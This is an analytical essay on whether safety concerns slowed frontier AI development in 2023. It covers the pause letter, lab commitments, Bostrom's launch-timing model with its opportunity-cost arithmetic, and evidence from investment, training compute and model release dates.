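# Did Safety Concerns Slow Frontier AI Development? The 2023 Slowdown Claim and the Evidence

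## What people meant by an AI slowdown in 2023

In 2023, people argued about whether safety concerns were slowing the development of frontier AI, and whether they should. "Frontier AI" is the field's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of labs trained such models that year, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some people warned that fear of AI would keep life-saving discoveries from patients. Others complained that the labs had ignored every call to slow down. The two groups often talked past each other, partly because "slowdown" meant several different things and partly because hardly anyone said what they were comparing the pace with.

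### From ChatGPT to the OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try, in November 2022 and described it as a research release. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a stronger model that also accepted images. OpenAI claimed in the announcement that GPT-4 performed at a human level on various professional and academic tests (excerpted in Willison 2023).

A public demand for a halt came within about two weeks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, is dated 22 March. Most people probably learned of it a week later, since Mila's notice *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day he signed. Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer, founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

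On 30 May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed. The statement did not call for a pause, so lab leaders could sign it and still train larger models.

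The US government then obtained promises from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed on 21 July to test their systems before release, guard the files that contain their models, label AI-generated content and report what their models can and cannot do. The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, applies mostly to future models more powerful than any then released. It does not limit training or the pace of development. One commitment is close to the opposite of a promise to slow down, since the companies agreed to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

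On 16 October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, named deceleration as an enemy and warned that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. Two weeks later, on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, met with the European Union at Bletchley in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to study the risks together, but they did not call for a pause.

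The evidence suggests that OpenAI's board did not remove Altman as chief executive to slow AI development, though the episode can look that way. The board, whose stated duty was to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity, removed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (OpenAI, 2023). *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how two interim chiefs came and went by 21 November and Altman returned. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair and, according to the summary OpenAI published, found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI is not a neutral publisher of that finding, but the board's own announcement is consistent with it and does not mention speed.

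### What the pause letter asked for

Much of the later confusion comes from loose paraphrases of the March letter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and "for at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing compliance.

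The letter made a narrow request. It did "not mean a pause on AI development in general", and the signatories asked researchers to turn to making existing systems more accurate, more secure and easier to interpret. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the proposal concerned the very few organisations able to train anything beyond GPT-4, not AI research as a whole or products already on the market.

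The meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4" was less clear. The institute suggested training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, as a workable proxy. A pause could then apply to every training run above some threshold, though the institute named no figure. A six-month pause on such runs would not necessarily have delayed the next model by six months. Engineers could have continued collecting data, ordering chips and testing ideas on smaller models, and a lab with no large run planned before the autumn would have been almost unaffected.

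More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by that September, according to the institute, and other tallies run higher. Among them were Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign, and the institute conceded that not all signatories agreed with it completely. Some of the names added early on were false.

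Even the signatories paraphrased the letter differently. In remarks published by the World Economic Forum, Russell objected to people who thought the letter banned AI research, then described it as a call to pause "the development and release" of more powerful models so that regulation could catch up. The letter covers training and doesn't mention holding back finished models. Journalists shortened it further, to a pause on AI development or a moratorium on advanced AI. By the autumn, two people disagreeing about "the pause" could have quite different proposals in mind.

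### Whether anyone said a slowdown was happening

People conflated three claims in 2023: that safety concerns were slowing AI down, that a slowdown would do harm, and that a slowdown was needed. These claims are logically independent. For example, someone can think a pause would lead to deaths and still want one if the danger from AI is large enough. Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, comes close to this position in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She urged people worried about those risks to take slowing AI seriously, but her list of technologies held back by caution includes strep A vaccines. The US banned human trials of these vaccines for decades, while strep A, by her estimate, was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

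Many people argued over whether a slowdown was needed or would be harmful, but it is hard to find anyone who said that one was under way.

Andreessen is the person most likely to be cited in support of the slowdown claim, but his statements are conditional. AI can save lives "if we let it", and any deceleration "will cost lives". He does write of deaths that were preventable by AI "that was prevented from existing", which sounds as if it had already happened, but he names no such AI. His worked example of caution doing harm is civilian nuclear power. A columnist at Fortune (2023) responded the next day by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The question was fair with regard to the pause letter, whose signatories had exempted nearly everything except the largest training runs.

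*High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of the year from DeepLearning.AI, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng founded, also describes a slowdown as something that could happen. It says that excessive worry about catastrophe "threatens to block" useful applications. A paragraph later, it complains that AI was moving too quickly for regulators to keep up.

Advocates of a slowdown said that it had not happened, even though they had a motive to claim success. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, accused AI companies of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. Reporters agreed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described work as "still charging ahead", and Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) opened by noting that there had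 been no moratorium. The White House wrote in July that the pace of innovation "continues to accelerate". Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the year's pause debate, discusses what kind of pause to have, such as one lasting only until a regulatory agency exists, which suggests that no pause was already in place.

Aguirre came closest to claiming an actual slowdown in his interview with Axios. He cited China, where chatbots and similar products needed official approval, as proof that governments can slow the release of AI when they want to. His example concerned when products reach the public, not when labs can build them.

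So no careful source from 2023 seems to have claimed that safety concerns had slowed frontier AI. The claim could still be true, because a slowdown could have happened unnoticed, and none of these people had measured one. But a 2023 quotation about the harm of deceleration is a prediction or a warning, so it can't be cited as testimony that deceleration took place.

### Three kinds of slowing

A carmaker offers an everyday version of each.

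- A **development slowdown** means that more capable models come into existence later than they would have without safety concerns. The carmaker stops designing its next engine for a year while it investigates a fire.
- A **release delay** means that a finished model reaches users later because of safety work, whether or not the next model is also late. The car is ready, but it spends six months in crash tests while the designers carry on with its successor.
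- An **access restriction** means that a company offers a model or a function only to some users or countries, or that the model refuses some requests. The car is on sale, but only in certain countries, and with a device that caps its speed.

GPT-4's release involved both a wait before launch and limits on what the model would answer. OpenAI reported spending six months making the model "safer and more aligned" before launch, and said it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Neither figure shows whether the model after GPT-4 came late. The six months are also an uncertain measure of caution, because Fortune (2023) described the period as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use, and a company with no safety worries would still have wanted an easy-to-use product.

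A release delay and a development slowdown can happen together. If the engineers who should be designing the next model are busy testing the current one for safety, the testing delays both the current model's release and the next model's development. This may not happen if a different team does the testing. A lab that trains its next model a year late will also release it late, even if it skips safety testing altogether.

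Grace's list of what "slowing down" might mean overlaps with these. It includes a general drop in the speed of AI progress (if funding fell, say), a shift of people and money away from riskier work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe. The pause letter combined a temporary halt to one kind of training with a shift of effort toward safer systems. A lab could have done both and still sped up its work on, for example, software for reading medical scans. Anyone arguing that a slowdown led to lost cures therefore needs to specify whether they mean a slowdown in AI generally or only in frontier AI.

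### Slower than what?

The slowdown claim is hard to assess mainly because the definition of a development slowdown includes the words "than they would have". People usually judge pace against the past, for example by whether new models are arriving faster than they did last year. The slowdown claim instead compares actual development with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if safety concerns had been absent and all else had been the same. Nobody can observe that counterfactual.

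The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a hypothetical lab takes 30 months to get from one model to the next, then 20 months to get to the one after that. It has sped up, but if it would have needed only 16 months without its safety work, safety concerns also slowed it by four months. Now suppose the second gap is 36 months because the lab could not buy enough chips. The lab has slowed down, but not because of safety concerns. Progress was rapid in 2023, but the pace of progress alone cannot confirm or refute the slowdown claim.

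If a model comes into existence at time *T*, and would have done so at time *T*₀ without safety concerns, the slowdown is *T* − *T*₀. Anyone can look up *T*, at least roughly, but *T*₀ has to be inferred.

It is also hard to keep "all else the same" when imagining AI development without safety concerns. OpenAI's board described the company as "deliberately structured" to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, benefits everyone. If concern about advanced AI had been absent since 2015, when OpenAI began, there might be no OpenAI and no ChatGPT. The question is much easier to answer if we remove that concern only from January 2023 and leave the labs with the staff, money and chips they had then. This shorter comparison suits a claim about 2023 better, but it leaves out any effect that safety concerns had on which labs existed by then.

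The competing views of 2023 were mostly different guesses about the sign of *T* − *T*₀, though people also disagreed about releases and access. Some thought safety concerns delayed benefits, because caution kept useful AI from being built or from reaching the people it would help. Others thought the concerns changed nothing, because the labs talked about danger but trained the models they would have trained anyway. Still others suspected that safety concerns sped AI up, because warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. These views are more compatible than their holders tended to assume. A lab can refuse a model to users who would have benefited from it in the same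 month that the model's reputation for danger attracts new investors.

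## The case that safety concerns delay discoveries and cost lives

The argument that safety concerns delayed benefits is about opportunity cost, the benefits people lose when something useful arrives later. If a cancer drug reaches patients in 2031 instead of 2030, the deaths from that cancer in between count as losses from the delay, whatever caused it.

Andreessen made the argument most forcefully in his manifesto, in a passage that TechRadar later reprinted as a quote of the day. He wrote that AI could fix "scores of common causes of death", from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire, and that preventing such AI from existing is "a form of murder". According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to him, and Andreessen was to appear at Schumer's AI forum the following week.

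More careful versions date from that spring. On 7 April, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held an online event titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Ng argued in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* that people were already building valuable tools for healthcare and education, that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all of them, and that a pause would therefore do a lot of harm. A contributor to City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, worried that "overly dire warnings" might lead people to halt a technology that could greatly improve their lives.

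A week after the event, Ng came close to claiming that AI pessimism was already doing harm. He wrote in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that the doomsayers' narrative "hampers innovation" and discourages individuals. But he gave no example, and elsewhere in the letter he wrote only that stoking fear "risks slowing down" progress.

The argument has four premises:

- AI will produce discoveries that save lives.
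- Safety concerns postpone the AI that produces them.
- The postponement carries through to patients.
- The lives lost outweigh any risk that the delay avoids.

### From a late model to a late cure

Hardly anyone disputes that AI can save lives. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, expect AI to help find cures. One possible exception is Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who believes that generative AI has no positive use, according to Fortune.

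Andreessen's examples fit AI in general much better than they fit frontier models. The pause letter covered only training runs larger than GPT-4's, and software that prevents car crashes doesn't obviously depend on a run of that size. This objection is weaker against Ng's version of the argument, because the tools he had in mind run on general-purpose models and improve when those models do.

The argument's weakest premise is that safety concerns postpone this AI, and the people who made the argument gave reasons to doubt it. Ng told his audience that asking labs to slow down did not seem practical, given the competition between companies and between countries. The City Journal critic wrote that no pause button exists and that AI progress will not stop globally. They could still consistently warn against a policy they expected to fail.

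The same critic argued that a pause could not prevent social disruption, because even if all work on AI stopped, researchers and programmers would still be nowhere near unlocking the full potential of existing models. By that reasoning, though, a pause would harm patients less than it seems, since doctors and scientists could keep finding new uses for GPT-4 while its successor was delayed.

LeCun opposed regulating research but accepted regulating products that might endanger the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aircraft. That policy could also delay releases, and patients can't benefit from a finished system while it is stuck in review. So he and the people he was criticising disagreed partly about when in the process to be cautious.

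A few months' delay in AI can delay a cure by just as long, even if the cure takes years to reach patients. Bostrom, whose paper is discussed below, notes that many medical innovations must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. Suppose trials take eight years. If AI finds a drug six months late, the trials start six months late and so do the prescriptions. The long trials postpone the deaths caused by this delay until the 2030s but don't prevent them.

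A delay in AI development delays a cure by less time only if something other than AI is holding up the cure. If hospitals can run a limited number of trials and there are already more candidate drugs than places, another drug takes the late candidate's place, and patients as a whole lose only the difference in benefit between the two. Six months of caution in an AI lab could plausibly delay when patients get a drug by anywhere from zero to about six months.

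### What six months would cost

Suppose that all of this holds and the full delay reaches patients. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that the AI in question would avert 1% of those deaths and arrives six months late:

60,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 300,000 lives

That is a terrible price. To find out what would justify it, compare it with the 8 billion people who would die in an extinction:

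300,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000375, or about 0.004 percentage points

The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in 27,000. On these figures, someone who thought that six months of extra safety work would cut the risk from 5% to 4.99% should accept the delay. Even if AI would prevent every death in the world, rather than 1% of them, a six-month delay would result in 30 million deaths and break even if it cut the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points.

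So the claim that the loss outweighs any risk avoided depends much less on medicine than on believing that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and that a delay would barely change the odds. Ng believed both, since he thought it implausible that AI would escape human control in the coming decades, or maybe centuries, and couldn't see how a six-month pause would help much on a fifty-year journey. His position is consistent, but it relies on rejecting the danger, so anyone who puts the risk at even a few percent needs a different argument for the same conclusion.

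The calculation leaves out a lot:

- **Life-years.** Many of the people whom new medicine saves are old. If each gained ten years, the delay would cost 3 million years of life. If the average person alive has 40 years left, extinction would cost 320 billion, and the break-even point falls to about 0.001 percentage points.
- **Future people.** Extinction also prevents everyone who would have been born later. Giving them any weight makes delay easier to justify.
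- **Uncertainty.** The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the example. On the other side, nobody can estimate extinction risk to within a whole percentage point, let alone a few thousandths of one.
- **Whether delay lowers risk at all.** It might raise it. The City Journal critic feared that the safety debate would let America's rivals get there first. In that case the delay costs lives and makes everyone less safe as well, and there is no trade-off to calculate.

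### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The most developed version of the opportunity-cost argument came more than two years after the manifesto, from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make people worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you, with ordinary mortality as the disease. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now.

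His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

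He then allows for waiting. Safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe today and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years is then

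waiting time = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting makes sense for as long as another month of safety work saves more expected life than another month of dying takes away. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, the bracket comes to 1.07 and the best wait is eight months. These are some of the other results, from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom posted on LessWrong:

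| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make the most sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so unless the risk is extreme, people might as well take their chances while they are still alive to benefit.

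The best wait also depends on other assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. It grows to 2.6 years if people discount future years at a rate of 3%, but falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. Adding the assumption that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth brings it back up to 1.1 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers.

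The model probably overstates the harm of short waits because it assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Real death rates start low and climb as people age, so the first few years of waiting should cause perhaps a third of the loss the model calculates, and later years a larger share.

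The part of the paper most relevant to 2023 separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to reach that point sooner than would happen by default and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says a pause that comes too early can backfire, since people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. A halt just after GPT-4 might have been too early in this sense, though he does not discuss that case.

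He does not recommend a policy, because nobody controls the timing and a bungled pause could do more harm than good. But Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, considers acceleration justified, largely because he expects it to benefit billions of people alive today, including through faster medical progress.

### Objections to gambling on a cure

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between superintelligence "now or never" a false dichotomy. They accept that delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths, except that they think superintelligence would kill the same people. They want society to help the sick through ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI for medicine, and brain preservation, which might let doctors revive patients one day. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody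 has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

The false-choice criticism applies to Bostrom's simplest model but not to the later ones, which allow a launch at any date. It has more force against his assumption that death rates stay the same until superintelligence arrives. He does consider a fall in death rates, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and a LessWrong commenter complained that this omission was strange in an otherwise thorough paper. Replying to another reader, Bostrom still gave no estimate, but he reasonably pointed out that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation, even though current methods may already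 work.

Much of this disagreement is about the probability of disaster, so someone can share Bostrom's ethics and still want a long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as nearly certain. With a 99% risk in Bostrom's basic timing model, the best wait is about 16 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and 35 years if it cuts it by 1% a year. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

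Other critics attack the ethics. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and reduces the interests of the living mostly to their own well-being. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the gamble. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life. Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which an author persuades readers with a striking claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom had answered similar complaints on LessWrong by saying that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, and that it is worth working out what each part of a complex moral view implies. The title and text of Bostrom's paper state the restriction to a person-affecting view,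 but the conclusion makes the surgery comparison without it, and readers are likely to remember the comparison.

One LessWrong reader rebuilt Bostrom's model to test how much leaving out future people matters. In doing so, the reader found an error in Bostrom's table. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3. The reader then supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they would still expect about 1,000 years of life, but the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. No case in the table still favoured an immediate launch. This crude test suggests that the case for hurrying depends on giving future people almost no weight.

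Superintelligence could also go badly without killing people. Some commenters feared that whoever controlled it might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, or that the extra centuries of life would go to the rich. Bostrom's models include neither outcome.

### Is withholding a benefit a harm?

By using the word "murder", Andreessen assigns blame for the deaths. LessWrong commenters argued about this. One who favoured acceleration compared a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. In the commenter's view, both harm patients.

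Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a factory that emits a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer, who can sue, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering the cure harms nobody, because patients have no right to the scientist's work, however much they would have gained from it. The commenter added that the difference doesn't depend on force, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without any threat of violence.

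The distinction between harming people and failing to help them doesn't change the arithmetic above, because a death counts the same either way, but it affects the burden of proof. People usually demand a much stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to help, so critics of a delay have an advantage if people accept that it is a harm.

The comparison with the gunman fits 2023 poorly. The pause letter was not binding, and the commitments the White House obtained were voluntary. A lab that chose to delay training its next model, if any did, would have been more like the scientist who retires. Murder also requires intent, and the people who wanted a pause were trying to prevent deaths. They may have been wrong about the danger, and such a mistake could still have led to many deaths.

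### A price for a delay nobody had measured

The argument estimates how many lives would be lost to a delay, and the number can be very high, but it provides no evidence that a delay occurred. The worked example assumes a six-month delay. With a two-week delay, the estimate falls to about 23,000 lives, and with no delay it falls to zero, however much good AI will do. If safety concerns instead brought frontier AI forward, the same reasoning implies that they saved lives, at least before counting the added risk.

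Bostrom's paper doesn't show how long the delay was either, because it is about when to launch a system that did not yet exist. Measuring the delay requires looking at what the labs spent, trained and released.

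## The case that development kept accelerating

People who thought that safety concerns changed nothing in 2023 can point to more money, bigger training runs and a steady stream of new models. That description of 2023 is mostly right, but it does much less to rule out a delay of a few months. Their case is also complicated by the fact that nobody released a clearly better model for about a year after GPT-4.

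### Six months after the pause letter

No lab announced a pause. On 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the letter's date, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told developers that a new model called Gemini was still in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, later estimated that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, said in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he said his main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether to continue at full speed, and he was delighted with the Senate hearings that followed. This looks a bit like changing the goal afterward, since the letter did call for an immediate pause. But if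 Tegmark really didn't expect one, the lack of a pause doesn't show that the letter had no smaller effect. When Albergotti asked whether AI had since progressed faster or slower than he expected, he answered "About as expected."

Anthony Aguirre had also changed his emphasis. He told Axios that the coming British summit was the best bet for "slowing down" AI and dismissed the White House commitments as "not nearly up to the task". Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection, one of the companies that made those commitments, thought the letter had backfired. In his view, its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

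Tegmark blamed competition for the lack of a pause. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* quotes him calling the contest "a race to the bottom". He told the Guardian that many executives privately wanted a pause but that no company could pause alone. He told Albergotti that the labs were like drivers speeding towards a cliff in thick fog, and that many of them hoped to gain enough power at the edge to stop everyone behind them.

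It is hard to know how much weight to give the executives' private regrets, since voicing them required no sacrifice. Still, a race would explain how executives could be sincerely worried and yet not slow down. In a race, one cautious lab also may not slow the frontier by much. Suppose OpenAI would have had a new best model in month 24 and Google would have matched it in month 27. If OpenAI delays by six months, the frontier advances only three months later than it would have, because Google gets there first.

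Six months after the pause letter, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) called the pause "more like a firing gun", and the journalist Albergotti wrote that companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI. Much of this coverage was about adoption, such as startups adding chatbots to their products. Adoption can grow rapidly for years using existing models, so it is poor evidence about when the next model will arrive.

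### What investors and technology companies spent

According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total. Private investment in AI as a whole fell by about 7%, to $96 billion, so investors were moving money from other kinds of AI to generative AI.

Much of the money for the leading labs came from larger technology companies. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which journalists put at $10 billion. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and in October, according to the Wall Street Journal, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic. The Microsoft deal came two months before the pause letter, so it isn't evidence that anyone ignored the letter. The Anthropic deals are better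 evidence because both investors made them after at least six months of public alarm.

Capital spending does not suggest that 2023 was a boom year. According to their financial statements, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, mostly on data centres, warehouses and the equipment inside them. In 2023, Amazon and Meta cut back, while Microsoft spent about 40% more. The combined total then rose steeply, to about $230 billion in 2024 and well over $350 billion in 2025. In February 2026, Amazon alone forecast about $200 billion for the year.

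Amazon had overbuilt its warehouses during the pandemic and was correcting for that in 2023, so the year's flat total is not evidence of caution about AI. Nor does the growth in generative AI investment prove that caution had no effect. If investors would have put $30 billion into generative AI in 2023 without safety concerns, then those concerns reduced investment by nearly $5 billion, even though it still grew almost eightfold.

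Labs also need time to turn money into models. A lab that raises a billion dollars has to order chips, wait for them, and find a building with enough power before it can start a large training run. The deals of late 2023 are therefore better evidence about the models of 2024 and 2025 than about those of 2023.

Revenue has grown faster every year since. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate rises towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company speeds up. Todd thinks the crucial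 question is whether Anthropic can sustain its rate once it makes up most of the total.

Investment has kept pace with development. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 came to $81 billion, according to Tech Trenches, a blog whose author is sceptical of the labs' safety warnings. That is more than three times all the private investment in generative AI in 2023.

### The size of the training runs

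Training compute is closer to what the pause letter was about. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra.

Google announced Gemini Ultra almost nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gemini Ultra used about 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4, close to the factor of about 2.8 expected if compute grows fourfold a year. At least one lab therefore went well past GPT-4's scale in 2023.

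It doesn't show that there was no delay. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then a delay of *d* months reduces the size of the largest model on any given date by a factor of

*g*^(*d*/12)

With *g* = 4, a one-month delay reduces it by a factor of 1.12, a three-month delay by 1.41 and a six-month delay by 2. Neither OpenAI nor Google published compute figures for these models, so Epoch AI estimated them from indirect evidence and could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. A three-month delay would therefore be undetectable in this series, and even a six-month delay would be hard to detect.

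The growth continued at roughly the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. That is 24 times the figure for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, and is again about fourfold growth a year.

### What the labs released

The *AI Index Report 2024* counts 149 new foundation models in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022. A foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Most of these were far smaller than GPT-4, so the count shows that a lot more organisations were training models, and very little about the frontier. The leading labs' main releases are more informative:

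| Date | Lab | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta | LLaMA, for researchers |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Claude |
| 10 May 2023 | Google | PaLM 2 |
| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and updated GPT-4 |
| 21 November 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2.1 |
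| 6 December 2023 | Google | Gemini Pro (Gemini Ultra announced) |
| 8 February 2024 | Google | Gemini Ultra |
| 15 February 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a limited preview |
| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 |

Three of these (PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2) came out in the six months after the letter's date. All three took less compute than GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimates, and none was clearly more capable, so a lab could have released any of them while complying fully with the pause. These releases therefore don't prove that the labs defied the letter, though people often cite them as proof. Gemini is better evidence of defiance, because it was in training during those months, although the public couldn't use it until December.

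Releases have become more frequent since then. In 2023 Anthropic released Claude and, 119 days later, Claude 2. In 2026, going by the dates in Tech Trenches, it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and, 48 days later, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But companies decide what counts as a new model, so they can double the number of releases by making each step half as big.

### The year without a successor to GPT-4

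The best evidence for a slowdown in 2023 is that the public frontier hardly moved. Google claimed in December that Gemini Ultra had beaten the best published results on 30 of 32 tests. On one of them, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects called MMLU, Google reported 90.0% against GPT-4's 86.4%, but it had let Gemini use 32 worked attempts at each question. When both models answered in the same simple way, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini 83.7%. The first public model with a strong claim to be better than GPT-4 was the largest version of Claude 3, in March 2024. It overtook GPT-4 later that month on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

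OpenAI was the lab best placed to move the frontier, but Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". He was responding to the pause letter, an early draft of which had apparently claimed otherwise. He did not offer safety as the reason GPT-5 wasn't in training, though he did say at the same event that he favoured more caution as models became more capable. By November he was telling the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

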